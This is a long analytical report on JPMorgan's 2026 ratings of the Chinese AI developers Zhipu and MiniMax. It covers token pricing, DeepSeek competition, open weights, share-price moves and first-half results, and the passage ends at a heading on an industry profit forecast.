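According to Tiger Brokers, JPMorgan argued in a report of 27 March that demand for AI jumps once models can complete whole tasks, rather than growing steadily. The bank thought coding tools and agents could cause such a jump in China in 2026, as they had in the United States a year earlier. Chinese models had caught up with the best American models of early 2025, and their prices were reasonable relative to Chinese wages. With OpenClaw, a tool for running agents, people were already moving from single questions to long tasks that use far more tokens.

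Long tasks also make reliability more valuable. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of such tasks (0.9²⁰), while one that gets 95% right finishes 36%. If an attempt with the weaker model costs 1 yuan, each finished task costs about 8.2 yuan. At 2 yuan per attempt, the better model costs about 5.6 yuan per finished task. Its developer could charge almost three times as much per attempt as the weaker model's before customers were worse off. This example overstates the gap somewhat, because good agents can notice a mistake and correct it.

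JPMorgan therefore expected prices to diverge. Developers with the best models could raise prices and still sell more, while models that were good enough but no longer improving would get cheaper even as usage grew. The bank also thought that a developer known for low prices would find it hard to move upmarket. These arguments would make up most of its case against MiniMax in June.

In February, JPMorgan had valued independent developers for their neutrality, but by the March report it thought this advantage was shrinking as Alibaba and Tencent sold more AI to businesses. All of these companies increasingly competed on the quality of their models, so neutrality did less to make up for an independent developer's weaker model.

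### Zhipu doubles its prices

Zhipu released GLM-5 on 11 February and raised the price of its coding subscription the next day. Longport reported that the company attributed the increase to fast growth in users and requests and to higher spending on computing power. When Zhipu announced its annual results, chief executive Zhang Peng said API prices had risen 83% in the first quarter while calls had grown 400%, according to Mo and Chen of Reuters.

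On 8 April Zhipu released GLM-5.1, which it said could work on one task for more than eight hours, and raised prices by another 10%, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026). Together the two increases multiply the price by 2.01 (1.83 × 1.10), which is probably what JPMorgan meant when it said Zhipu had doubled its API prices.

The size of the April increase is uncertain. At launch, GLM-5 cost $1.00 per million new input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. In June, VentureBeat listed GLM-5.1 at $1.40 and $4.40, about 40% more. CnTechPost reported a 10% increase based on prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, and may have used a different starting price.

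Usage that grows after a price rise is good evidence of strong demand but weaker evidence of pricing power. Zhipu's customers were paying more for new models, which also cost more to run. GLM-5 uses 40 billion parameters for each token, compared with 32 billion in GLM-4.5, according to SemiAnalysis. Demand for coding agents was rising across the industry, so usage might have grown faster at the old price.

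Zhipu was also short of computing power. Its managers told analysts that demand was roughly one to two times the number of calls it could handle in a day, according to Dolphin Research. A company in that position can lose some customers to a price rise and still use all its servers. But cheaper Chinese models were easy to find, so the customers who stayed must have thought GLM was worth the extra money.

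### DeepSeek makes ordinary AI cheaper

In the spring, DeepSeek released its V4 models and cut its price for cached input by 90%. It also offered V4 at a 75% discount until 5 May. Zhipu's shares fell 3.4% and MiniMax's fell 10%, according to AllMind's *Zhipu, Minimax shares sink further as DeepSeek spurs competition concerns*.

The price of cached input matters a lot for agents. A coding agent may send dozens of requests during one task, each repeating the same files and instructions with a little new text. Most of its input is therefore already cached, so a low price for cached input can reduce the total bill more than a low output price.

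JPMorgan noted that GLM-5.1 ranked above V4 and that Zhipu could charge several times as much, AASTOCKS reported. But the bank thought the next GLM model had to widen the lead, especially in work where repeating a failed task costs more than the tokens. Otherwise, Zhipu might lose the customers who care most about price and end up with a smaller, higher-margin business.

### MiniMax launches M3 at half price

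MiniMax released M3 on 1 June. The full price was $0.60 per million new input tokens and $2.40 per million output tokens, twice that of its predecessor, M2.7, but MiniMax sold the model at half price from the first day. VentureBeat reported that the discount would last a week, and LLM Gateway's *MiniMax M3* showed a countdown with about six and a half days left.

On 8 June, when the one-week discount was due to end, MiniMax made it permanent. Its price list, *Pay as You Go*, shows the original prices crossed out beside the words "Permanent 50% off". For requests of up to 512,000 input tokens, M3 now costs the same as M2.7: $0.30 for new input, $0.06 for cached input and $1.20 for output.

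Customers who bought directly from MiniMax therefore apparently never had to pay the doubled price, but some who bought through resellers did. CloudBase, a platform for software developers, charged the full price until 6 July, according to its *Notice on MiniMax-M3 Model Price Reduction* (2026).

Press accounts of JPMorgan's report leave out the launch discount. 卜 wrote that MiniMax launched M3 at about twice M2.7's price and halved the price a week later. 智通财经's *小摩：升智谱(02513)目标价至1,400港元* (2026) also gets the date wrong. It puts the launch on 8 June and the cut a week later, which would be three days after the JPMorgan report that discussed the cut.

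JPMorgan evidently knew the lower price before the downgrade. It published a note on M3 on 4 June, and the summary on researchreports.pages.dev gives the model's price as $0.30 and $1.20. The bank called this attractive and kept its target of HK$1,100. Eight days later M3's price was the same, but the target was HK$400. The change was in the prospect of a higher price once the discount ended. That is a good reason to lower a profit forecast, but it doesn't show that customers tried M3 at a high price and turned it down.

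### The argument of 12 June

According to 卜, JPMorgan reasoned that customers wanted more AI than developers had the computing power to supply. A developer with a sought-after model could therefore sell all its capacity without lowering the price. If it cut the price anyway, it was admitting that customers wouldn't pay extra for its model.

JPMorgan trusted prices more than benchmarks, because a price is public and the company that sets it knows its own customers best. The bank still compared prices with test results, user votes and evidence of actual use, and was most confident when all four agreed.

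It said that a model developer deserves a high valuation only if it passes three tests:

- It repeatedly releases models that are among the best available.
- It has shown that it can charge more and keep its customers.
- Customers continue to use its models in their daily work.

JPMorgan thought Zhipu had passed the first two with GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and its price rises. The bank thought MiniMax had not released a leading Chinese model since M2, and MiniMax had now given up its higher price. "Zhipu and MiniMax ran the same experiment, but with opposite results," the bank wrote, in translation. The experiments were less alike than the bank suggested, because Zhipu charged its higher prices for months, while MiniMax hardly charged its higher price at all.

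The third test is the hardest to apply. Banks with GLM built into their systems will probably keep using it, but a programmer can switch models in minutes. JPMorgan acknowledged that customers of most Chinese independent developers could still switch easily, which lets them divide requests among several models. Its evidence for Zhipu was a few months of growing usage. Figures on how many customers stayed for a year would have been more convincing, but the price rises were too recent for that.

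The table gives the changes JPMorgan made on 12 June. The share prices come from Caixin Global.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Overweight, unchanged | Neutral, previously overweight |
| Price target | HK$1,400, previously HK$950 | HK$400, previously HK$1,100 |
| Closing share price, 12 June | HK$1,097 | HK$396 |
| Revenue forecasts, 2026–27 | Up 26–42% for 2026–30 as a whole | Up 34–74% |
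| Revenue forecasts, 2028–30 | See above | Down 5–21% |
| Adjusted losses, 2026–28 | Smaller than before | $2.3 billion in total, previously $1.4 billion |

When JPMorgan downgraded MiniMax's shares, it also raised its revenue forecasts for the company for the next two years. The bank thought MiniMax could sell more while the industry was short of capacity because it was fairly flexible in obtaining computing power. But it expected those sales to earn less, and it was less sure that customers would still need MiniMax's models after 2027.

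This was a large change from February, when MiniMax's main attraction was its range of products and foreign customers. The bank now believed that pricing power would depend more on a model's ability than on the number of products or users, according to 信報's *大行報告丨摩通降稀宇科技評級 大降目標價逾60%*.

The downgrade came too late to spare existing MiniMax shareholders a 53% fall in the share price since 29 May. After that fall, the new target was almost the same as the market price. Zhipu's old target had been 13% below its share price, even though JPMorgan rated the stock overweight.

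JPMorgan also named developments that would change its mind. MiniMax could regain its overweight rating if it launched its next main model at a higher price and kept that price for a full quarter, if independent tests showed it had caught up with China's best models, or if its video and other media products brought in clearly higher revenue. Stable API prices would also help if more customers stayed and gross margins were attractive. For Zhipu, the warning signs were a new DeepSeek model that forced it to cut prices, or customers leaving because of the price increases it had already made.

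### Comparing the models' prices

JPMorgan's blended token price, with ten input tokens per output token and 80% of input cached, is:

Blended price = [10 × (0.8 × cached input price + 0.2 × new input price) + output price] ÷ 11

CloudBase's reduced prices for M3 are 2.1 yuan per million tokens for new input, 0.42 yuan for cached input and 8.4 yuan for output. The calculation has two steps:

- Average input price: 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 2.1 = 0.756 yuan
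- Blended price: (10 × 0.756 + 8.4) ÷ 11 ≈ 1.45 yuan

This matches the figure 卜 gives for M3 after the cut. The other blended prices in the table also come from 卜's account.

| Model | Developer | Yuan per million tokens | Compared with M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 7.20 | 5.0 times |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 5.45 | 3.8 times |
| M3 after the cut | MiniMax | 1.45 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.11 | 0.8 times |
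| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 0.38 | 0.3 times |

At full price, M3 would have cost 2.90 yuan, still about half as much as GLM-5.1. The cut moved it close to DeepSeek's prices. JPMorgan thought this position was difficult because DeepSeek and the platform companies could undercut MiniMax on simple work while developers with better models won the demanding work.

Whether M3 or V4 Pro is cheaper depends on how much of the input is cached. V4 Pro costs $0.435 for new input and $0.87 for output, according to VentureBeat. If none of the input is cached, its blended price is about $0.47, compared with $0.38 for M3. M3 would therefore cost less for summarising thousands of different documents, but V4 Pro would probably be cheaper for a coding agent that keeps sending the same files.

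### Other reasons to cut a price

JPMorgan's conclusion depends on each developer being short of capacity, which a shortage across the industry doesn't guarantee. Zhipu had more requests than it could handle. MiniMax, by JPMorgan's account, had some flexibility to get more computing power, so it could reasonably charge less per token if a low price brought in many more users. Programmers can also try a new model easily, so a cheap first week is a normal way to launch one.

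ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Xiaomi cut prices in the same period as MiniMax, and the five companies' cuts ranged from 50% to 99%, according to AI Weekly's *Five Chinese AI Labs Cut Token Prices Up to 99%*. Alibaba halved the price of Qwen3.7-Max, the most expensive model in JPMorgan's comparison, for the 618 shopping festival. A holiday discount is not necessarily a sign of weakness, because it is poor evidence of whether customers will pay full price in July.

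Analysts at Bank of America thought that developers were cutting prices because their models were becoming more alike. That supports JPMorgan's doubts about MiniMax, but it is also a problem for Zhipu, whose higher price depends on a clear difference in quality.

Lower costs are another possible reason. M3 uses a new design that selects the relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing every part with every other. VentureBeat reported MiniMax's claim that, for an input of a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth as much computation per token as its predecessor. Most requests are much shorter, so the average saving must be smaller. JPMorgan raised its forecast of MiniMax's losses, so it evidently didn't expect the saving to cover the price cut.

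When inference gets cheaper, a developer with strong pricing power can keep the savings as profit instead of lowering its prices. Zhipu's cost per token fell by 80% in the first half of the year, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology, but Zhipu still raised its prices.

Competition from DeepSeek is the most convincing explanation. At full price, M3 would have cost 2.6 times as much as V4 Pro on JPMorgan's measure. 许's *DeepSeek 2.0时刻？* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave both models 44 points on its general index. MiniMax had little chance of charging so much more for a model with the same score. JPMorgan was probably right that M3 didn't deserve a premium, although its account of the price "experiment" was too simple. DeepSeek's low prices could also change, and it did raise them in August.

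MiniMax had some pricing power before M3. It raised the price of cached input from $0.03 for M2.5 to $0.06 for M2.7 and kept its other prices the same. Under JPMorgan's assumptions, this increased the blended price by about 12%.

### M3 against GLM-5.1

Independent rankings put M3 closer to GLM-5.1 than the two models' prices suggest. In early June M3 was fourth, with 1,531 points, on Code Arena's web development ranking, which is based on users' votes. The summary of JPMorgan's 4 June note says M3 was competing closely there with GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. M3 was fifth among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis tests. JPMorgan's later report placed GLM-5.1 near the top of the Chinese models for coding, so Zhipu probably had a modest lead.

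M3 did better in MiniMax's own tests. It scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 55.4% but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%.

GLM-5.1 cost almost four times as much as M3 after the cut. JPMorgan would explain this by saying that a small advantage at each step becomes a large one over a long task, as in its March example. Votes on short web projects can't test this well. A company that leaves an agent working overnight may pay four times as much for a model that fails less often. But many customers don't have such tasks, and Zhipu's high price gave them a reason to try M3.

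### Why Zhipu rose by up to 48% on 15 June

On Monday 15 June, the first trading day after JPMorgan's report, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 47.68%, from HK$1,097 to HK$1,620, according to 财新网's *智谱盘中一度涨近48% 新模型GLM-5.2已全量开放* (2026). They closed at HK$1,457, up 32.8%, the South China Morning Post reported. Bloomberg's headline, reproduced in NowPrice's *Zhipu Shares Surge 48% After JPMorgan Lifts Price Target*, links the jump to JPMorgan, but other events since Friday may also have contributed.

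On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to 许, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use them. Anthropic then shut off both models worldwide, less than 72 hours after their release.

Zhipu responded on Saturday afternoon by opening its new model, GLM-5.2, to all subscribers of its coding plan. It promised to publish the weights within days and said advanced AI should not be something a few people can take back at any time, according to 券商中国's *盘中大涨近48%，AI产业链异动* (2026). Bank of America began covering Zhipu and MiniMax with buy ratings, according to The Next Web (2026).

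MiniMax's share price helps separate these causes, because the American order and Bank of America's ratings were good news for both companies. The table draws on 东方财富网's *Anthropic旗舰模型遭美管制 智谱股价盘中暴涨47%* (2026), 金融界's *智谱一度飙升48%* (2026) and 财联社's *大模型概念港股异动 Anthropic退场智谱接棒* (2026).

| 15 June | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Up almost 15% | – |
| Highest point before 9:47 | Up almost 48% | Up more than 8% |
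| 9:47 | Up 34% | Up 2% |
| 10:37 | Up 34% | Down 1% |
| Midday | Up 28% | – |

The shared news can't explain most of the difference, but it may have had a larger effect than MiniMax's small movement suggests, because JPMorgan's downgrade was lowering MiniMax's shares at the same time. If the downgrade alone would have lowered them by 10%, the shared news must have raised them by about 10% to leave them down 1% at 10:37. If it raised Zhipu's shares by the same amount, Zhipu still gained about 22% for reasons of its own.

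Those reasons include GLM-5.2 and JPMorgan's higher target, but GLM-5.2 seems more important. JPMorgan's case rested mainly on price rises that investors had known about since April, and Zhipu's shares passed the new HK$1,400 target within minutes. GLM-5.2 was new information, and programmers could immediately start using it in place of Claude. The American order probably also helped Zhipu more than MiniMax, because Zhipu was better known for coding.

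Still, the order's direct effect on Zhipu's sales was probably small at first. Few businesses could already have depended on two models less than three days old, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older ones. Investors were more likely betting that foreign companies would now worry about losing access to American models in general, and would want a model they could download and keep.

Some of the jump may have been a rebound. Caixin Global reported that Zhipu had fallen 45% from its 29 May peak as the date neared when early investors could sell their shares. Even after Monday's rise, it was 27% below that peak. But MiniMax had fallen further and hardly recovered, so a general rebound can't have been the main cause.

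### GLM-5.2 and a less visible price rise

JPMorgan raised its forecasts for Zhipu again later that week. According to 许, its analysts argued that GLM-5.2 was in effect another price increase, because Zhipu charged the higher rate for all uses of it after charging lower rates for some uses of GLM-5.1. Zhipu had improved the model mainly through post-training rather than by making it much larger, so running it cost about the same.

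The published rate apparently hadn't changed. 许 puts GLM-5.2's prices 72% to 82% below those of Claude Opus 4.8, which cost $5 for input and $25 for output. That works out at about $1.40 and $4.50, almost exactly what GLM-5.1 cost. Zhipu could charge much more than DeepSeek but was still far cheaper than the leading American developers.

GLM-5.2 also gave JPMorgan better evidence of Zhipu's technical lead than it had on 12 June. The model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, seven points above both M3 and V4 Pro. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), later judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release on 16 June. But GLM-5.2 couldn't process images, and it scored 13 on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.

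## July to September 2026: open models, half-year results and a new profit forecast

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, the model that helped lift Zhipu's shares in June, and sell access to it without paying Zhipu. JPMorgan nevertheless raised its price target for Zhipu from HK$1,800 to HK$2,000 in early July, arguing that open weights help developers with strong models. It thought open weights hurt developers with weaker models, and cut its target for MiniMax from HK$400 to HK$300.

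### How a developer can profit from a free model

Many investors saw open weights simply as lost revenue. According to Xu, JPMorgan thought this was right but incomplete. Publishing the weights gives a developer less control over who uses its model, but many more people try it. Some of them become paying customers if the model is clearly better than others, but otherwise they can compare prices and switch more easily.

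JPMorgan says people would pay for the official API because it is a better product than the free download. The downloaded weights are fixed at release. The developer keeps improving the version behind its API, using what it learns from live requests, and usually doesn't publish all of those improvements. Two services with the same model name can therefore come to differ in how well they use tools or handle long inputs.

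The official API can also be cheaper. JPMorgan estimated from OpenRouter data that a typical month's work on DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $24 to $41 through DeepSeek and $85 to $196 through some other hosts. Xu puts the difference at 6 to 12 times, but these amounts differ by only about two to eight times.

Part of the difference came from caching. DeepSeek already had 93.5% of the input stored, so it charged the much lower cached rate for it. At DeepSeek's prices in July, 3 yuan per million tokens for new input and 0.025 yuan for cached input, the average input price depended heavily on that percentage:

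| Input already cached | Average input price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 93.5% | 0.22 yuan |
| 80% | 0.62 yuan |
| 50% | 1.51 yuan |

A host with the same prices but only half of the input cached would have charged seven times as much for input. Small hosts probably find it hard to match DeepSeek, because cached text only helps if the customer's next request reaches a machine that still has it.

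MiniMax had the same kind of advantage. Other hosts charged similar output prices for M3, but MiniMax cached more of the input and was among the fastest. Despite the efficient API, JPMorgan still doubted that M3 was good enough for customers to pay extra.

JPMorgan saw outside hosts as a way for Zhipu to grow without buying more computing power. Amazon's cloud marketplace sold GLM-5.2 as Zhipu's own API, while Microsoft offered it through Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models. JPMorgan thought the share price already reflected Zhipu's goal of $1 billion in ARR by the end of the year, so further gains depended on this wider distribution. It called the benefit an option rather than reliable near-term revenue. Even so, an extra HK$200 per share is a large value for an option, equal to about HK$90 billion for the whole company.

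### The limit on prices

Publishing a model's weights limits how much its developer can charge, because other companies can host the same model. Suppose outside hosts sell it for 4 yuan per million tokens and customers would pay 1 yuan more for the official version. The developer can't charge more than 5 yuan without losing those customers. If the nearest comparable model from another developer costs 10 yuan, the developer could have charged almost twice as much by keeping its weights private.

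This limit costs the strongest developers the most, because a developer with an ordinary model can't charge much anyway and gives up little by publishing the weights. JPMorgan is probably right that publishing the weights attracts more users to a strong model, but its developer also gives up more pricing power.

The limit had not yet stopped Zhipu from raising prices. However, Zhipu raised them during a shortage of computing power, when outside hosts had little spare capacity to undercut it. If chips become plentiful, the price of an open model should fall towards the cost of running it. The DeepSeek comparison doesn't refute this objection, because DeepSeek kept its API cheap partly by choice.

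Zhipu, by then renamed Z.AI in English, gives another reason for openness in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It argues that wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks. That is true of its own API, but much less so of outside hosts, which have no obligation to share their customers' requests with Zhipu.

### Comparing capability and price

In a 16 August report, JPMorgan judged Chinese models by capability and price together. According to 董, it used the idea of a Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no rival is more capable at the same or a lower price, or equally capable at a lower price.

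A developer can reach the frontier by offering the most capable model or the cheapest one at a given level of capability. JPMorgan preferred developers of the most capable models because their prices depend less on what weaker competitors charge, and because each improvement can create new demand, as when coding models progressed from completing lines to working on whole projects. The bank expected competition among cheap models to intensify, so that only developers with lower underlying costs could keep a lead.

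The day after the report, DeepSeek raised its prices. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) puts the largest increase at 1,100%, for V4 Pro's cached input, which rose from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan per million tokens at peak times. Uncached input rose from 3 to 9 yuan and output from 6 to 27 yuan. According to TechNode, peak times are 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, and prices are half as much at other times.

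DeepSeek wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably", according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Warns of ‘Significant’ Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals* reported that demand for computing was still growing faster than supply. The increase also largely reversed an earlier discount. V4 Pro's rates ranged from 0.1 to 24 yuan before DeepSeek cut them by 75% in the spring, according to The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Price Cut Made Permanent At 75%*. Its blended price is now about 5% above the original price at peak times and about half the original price at other times.

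The table uses JPMorgan's August assumptions of ten input tokens per output token and 90% cached input (up from 80% in June). GLM-5.3 is assumed to cost the same as GLM-5.2, as 董 indicates. Scores come from the Artificial Analysis index.

| Blended price, yuan per million tokens | Before 17 August | After, peak | After, off-peak | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 4.91 | 60 |
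| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.84 | 3.52 | 1.76 | 44 (spring version) |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.29 | 1.17 | 0.59 | – |

GLM-5.3 was near the capable end of the frontier before and after the price rise. Before the rise, V4 Pro had the same score as M3 and cost about a third less, so M3 was inside the frontier. Afterwards, M3 was cheaper than V4 Pro at any time of day, but DeepSeek had just released a new version of V4 Pro, and V4 Flash was still cheaper than M3. JPMorgan concluded that M3 had no clear advantage in capability or value.

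The bank thought the price rise gave MiniMax some relief, but stressed that DeepSeek could reverse it. The bank left its 2026 revenue forecast for MiniMax unchanged and raised those for 2027 to 2030 by 11–21%, which is hard to reconcile with that warning because a temporary benefit should help most in the near term. Optimism about MiniMax's new video model, Hailuo H3, may explain part of the increase.

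The relief is also smaller abroad. In summer, a New York office working nine to five uses DeepSeek between 9 p.m. and 5 a.m. Beijing time, so it never pays the peak price. This matters for MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue outside mainland China.

Zhipu probably benefited too, because the price gap between GLM-5.3 and V4 Pro narrowed. GLM-5.3 had cost almost six times as much as V4 Pro. After V4 Pro's price rise, it cost 1.4 times as much at peak times and 2.8 times as much otherwise.

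DeepSeek's new prices also show how open weights can limit what a developer charges. DeepSeek published the weights of the new V4 Pro (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*), so other hosts can sell the same model. Each of DeepSeek's peak rates is at least three times the old one. The monthly workload that cost $24 to $41 in July would therefore cost at least $72 to $123 at peak times, which overlaps with the $85 to $196 that other hosts charged. If their prices stay the same, DeepSeek can't raise its own much further before some customers can save money by switching to another host.

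### Zhipu releases a cheap model

MiniMax's position became harder again in late August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu reports the model performs better than GLM-5.2 at a tenth of the price. If the price cut applies to every rate, its blended price is about 0.49 yuan, well under half of M3's. GLM-5.2 had already scored seven points more than M3, so M3 was now clearly behind on both price and performance.

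JPMorgan had pointed out earlier in the month that Zhipu had started with a more capable model and could later make it cheaper to run without losing capability. GLM-5.3-Flash partly fits that argument, although it is a new design rather than a cheaper way of running GLM-5.3. It is also a risk for Zhipu, because a customer who switches to it from GLM-5.2 has to use ten times as many tokens to spend the same amount.

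Zhipu first tested the model anonymously on OpenRouter and OpenCode, where people used more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Such tests are usually free, so the usage is better evidence of interest than of willingness to pay.

Prices per token can exaggerate how much cheaper a model is. Zhipu quotes figures from Artificial Analysis of about $0.045 per test task for GLM-5.3-Flash and about $0.20 for its main models. Flash costs about 22% as much per task as the main models, compared with 10% as much per token, which suggests that it uses roughly twice as many tokens. JPMorgan's frontier would be more useful if it compared the cost of finished tasks.

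### The first-half results

The next table compares the two companies' unaudited results. MiniMax's figures come from its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), and Zhipu's are converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. MiniMax's cash figure includes investments, while Zhipu's excludes them.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB 954 million ($142 million) | $117 million |
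| Growth from first half of 2025 | 400% | 283% |
| Share from API and business services | 86.5% (cloud only) | 63.4% |
| Gross profit | RMB 252 million ($37 million) | $21 million |
| Gross margin (first half of 2025) | 26.4% (50.0%) | 17.9% (12.1%) |
| Research and development | RMB 2,131 million ($317 million) | $297 million |
| Loss for the period | RMB 2,072 million ($308 million) | $358 million |
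| Adjusted loss | RMB 1,964 million ($292 million) | $293 million |
| Cash at end of June | RMB 3,994 million ($594 million) | $1,323 million |

The two companies' businesses had become much more alike. Zhipu's cloud revenue rose from RMB 29 million to RMB 825 million, while MiniMax's revenue from its open platform and other business services grew from $9 million to $74 million. Revenue from MiniMax's consumer products doubled to $43 million but fell from 70% of the company's total to 37%.

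Zhipu's on-premise revenue fell by 20.5%, to RMB 129 million, and the gross margin on it fell from 59.1% to 37.9%. Sales of installed general-purpose models dropped by more than half. Revenue from agents for businesses quadrupled to RMB 56 million, but the agents required a lot of development work, which lowered their margin.

The cloud business's gross margin rose to 24.6%, from −0.4% a year earlier, and it supplied about four-fifths of Zhipu's gross profit. Zhipu's total gross profit was still equal to only a small part of its research budget.

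Zhipu's gross profit was growing more slowly than comparisons with the first half of 2025 suggest. Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026) gives Zhipu's 2025 gross profit as RMB 297 million, of which about RMB 201 million came in the second half. From that half to the first half of 2026, revenue rose by 79% but gross profit rose by only 25%.

The contrast is sharper at MiniMax, where gross margin fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025 (calculated by subtracting first-half from full-year results) to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. Revenue was 2.4 times that of the previous six months, but gross profit rose by only about a quarter. The June price cut can't explain most of this, because it affected only the last month. The main reason is probably that API sales had lower margins than consumer products. This supports JPMorgan's reasoning in June, when it raised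 its near-term forecasts of both MiniMax's revenue and its losses.

虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) calculates that Zhipu's extra gross profit covered less than 30% of its extra research spending. At MiniMax the figure was about 10%. Both companies met JPMorgan's March condition that gross profit grow faster than research spending, but only in percentage terms, and the gap between the two amounts widened at both.

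### Sales since June and what they reveal about prices

Sales accelerated sharply over the summer. Zhipu's ARR reached $1.6 billion in August, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), up from $1 billion in early July. At that rate, August alone brought in about RMB 900 million, almost as much as the first half. 财新网's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) puts MiniMax's August ARR at $800 million, or about $67 million for the month, compared with a monthly average of $19 million in the first half.

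In April, JPMorgan calculated that the two companies' share prices implied ARR of about $1 billion and $700 million by December. Both companies passed those levels four months early.

Zhipu's claims about prices need more caution. It reported that its average API price had risen about 101% since the start of the year and that its token volume had grown more than 40-fold. If revenue per token had doubled too, total revenue would have grown about 80-fold, and August's RMB 900 million would imply only about RMB 11 million in January. But the cloud business averaged about RMB 27 million a month in the second half of 2025, so revenue per token must have risen much less than 101%, and may have fallen.

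The gross margin supports the same conclusion. In 2025 Zhipu spent about 81 yuan to earn 100 yuan of cloud revenue. At twice the price, and with the 80% reduction in cost per token that Zhipu reports, it would have spent about 8 yuan per 100 yuan of revenue, a margin of 92%. Timing explains part of the difference from the reported margin, since the accounts stop in June and the changes happened gradually. Subscriptions probably explain much of the rest, because a programmer on a fixed monthly plan can use far more tokens without paying more. Free tests also add to token use.

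This weakens the evidence for Zhipu's pricing power, which was central to JPMorgan's case in June. Customers accepted higher list prices, but a growing share of their usage may have come through plans with much lower prices per token.

### Cash

MiniMax had about 27 months of cash at the first-half rate of adjusted loss, compared with about 50 months at the end of 2025. But it used more cash than the adjusted loss. It started the year with $1,050 million, raised about $620 million from its listing and borrowed $98 million, but had $1,323 million left in June. It had used more than $400 million, partly because it bought equipment and its prepayments and other receivables rose by about $250 million. At that rate, the remaining cash would last less than 20 months.

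By a similar calculation, Zhipu appears to have used roughly RMB 4 billion in six months, about twice its adjusted loss, though some of that may have gone into investments. It also increased its bank loans from RMB 690 million to RMB 2.2 billion. The July share sales removed the immediate pressure on both companies. Zhipu sold its new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026).

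### How the February forecasts had held up

| February forecast | Evidence by September | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth averaging 127% a year at Zhipu and 138% at MiniMax | 400% and 283% in the first half | Exceeded so far |
| Rising cloud revenue and margins at Zhipu | Revenue up 28-fold, margin of 24.6% | Met |
| On-premise work as Zhipu's stable base | Revenue down 20.5%, margin down 21 points | Missed |
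| MiniMax's growth mainly abroad | Foreign share of revenue down from 72% to 61% | Partly missed |
| Outside funding of RMB 5 billion for Zhipu and $700 million for MiniMax in 2026 | About RMB 27 billion and $2.1 billion raised in July | Far exceeded |
| Training falling from 93% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 to 32% in 2030 | Perhaps 73% in the first half | On course |
| First profits in 2029 | Larger adjusted losses at both companies | Too early to judge |

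The revenue forecasts were much too low for 2026. At the average growth rates forecast, Zhipu's revenue would have been about RMB 1.6 billion for the year and MiniMax's about $188 million. If sales stayed at their August level until December, Zhipu's revenue would be about RMB 6 billion and MiniMax's at least $450 million. Analysts expected RMB 5 billion for Zhipu, according to The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half loss narrows*.

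JPMorgan was right that the API would be Zhipu's source of growth, but wrong that its on-premise business would be stable. Zhipu says that it became more selective about on-premise work and that some customers moved to its cloud service. The bank had expected customers to stay because regulation required them to have their own copy and switching was expensive. Those who moved evidently had no such requirement, and may have included many of the internet and technology companies that made up more than half of Zhipu's on-premise business before 2025.

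Without this anchor, Zhipu's revenue is less predictable, because API customers can switch developers more easily. Zhipu's ten largest customers used 98 times as many tokens a day in August as at the start of the year. That suggests they had moved from trying the models to relying on them, but also that losing a few of these customers could hurt Zhipu's revenue.

JPMorgan also hadn't planned for MiniMax's revenue to grow faster in mainland China than abroad, as 卜 (2026) points out it did in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Revenue rose more than fivefold in mainland China, to $46 million, and a little over threefold elsewhere. Each additional domestic customer weakens the protection from Chinese price competition that the bank had liked in February.

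The estimate for training uses what Zhipu calls its compute multiplier, the cloud revenue it earns per yuan spent on computing. The multiplier rose about 14-fold while cloud revenue rose 28-fold, so total spending on computing roughly doubled, to about RMB 2.3 billion. The cloud service's direct costs were RMB 622 million, or about 27% of that spending, which leaves about 73% for training.

Training costs may not keep falling so smoothly. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie said on the results call that the extra post-training behind GLM-5.3 took only one month, according to 第一财经's *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026). But Zhipu expects the benefits of post-training to run out eventually, and it was already training a larger base model.

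### A profit forecast for the whole industry

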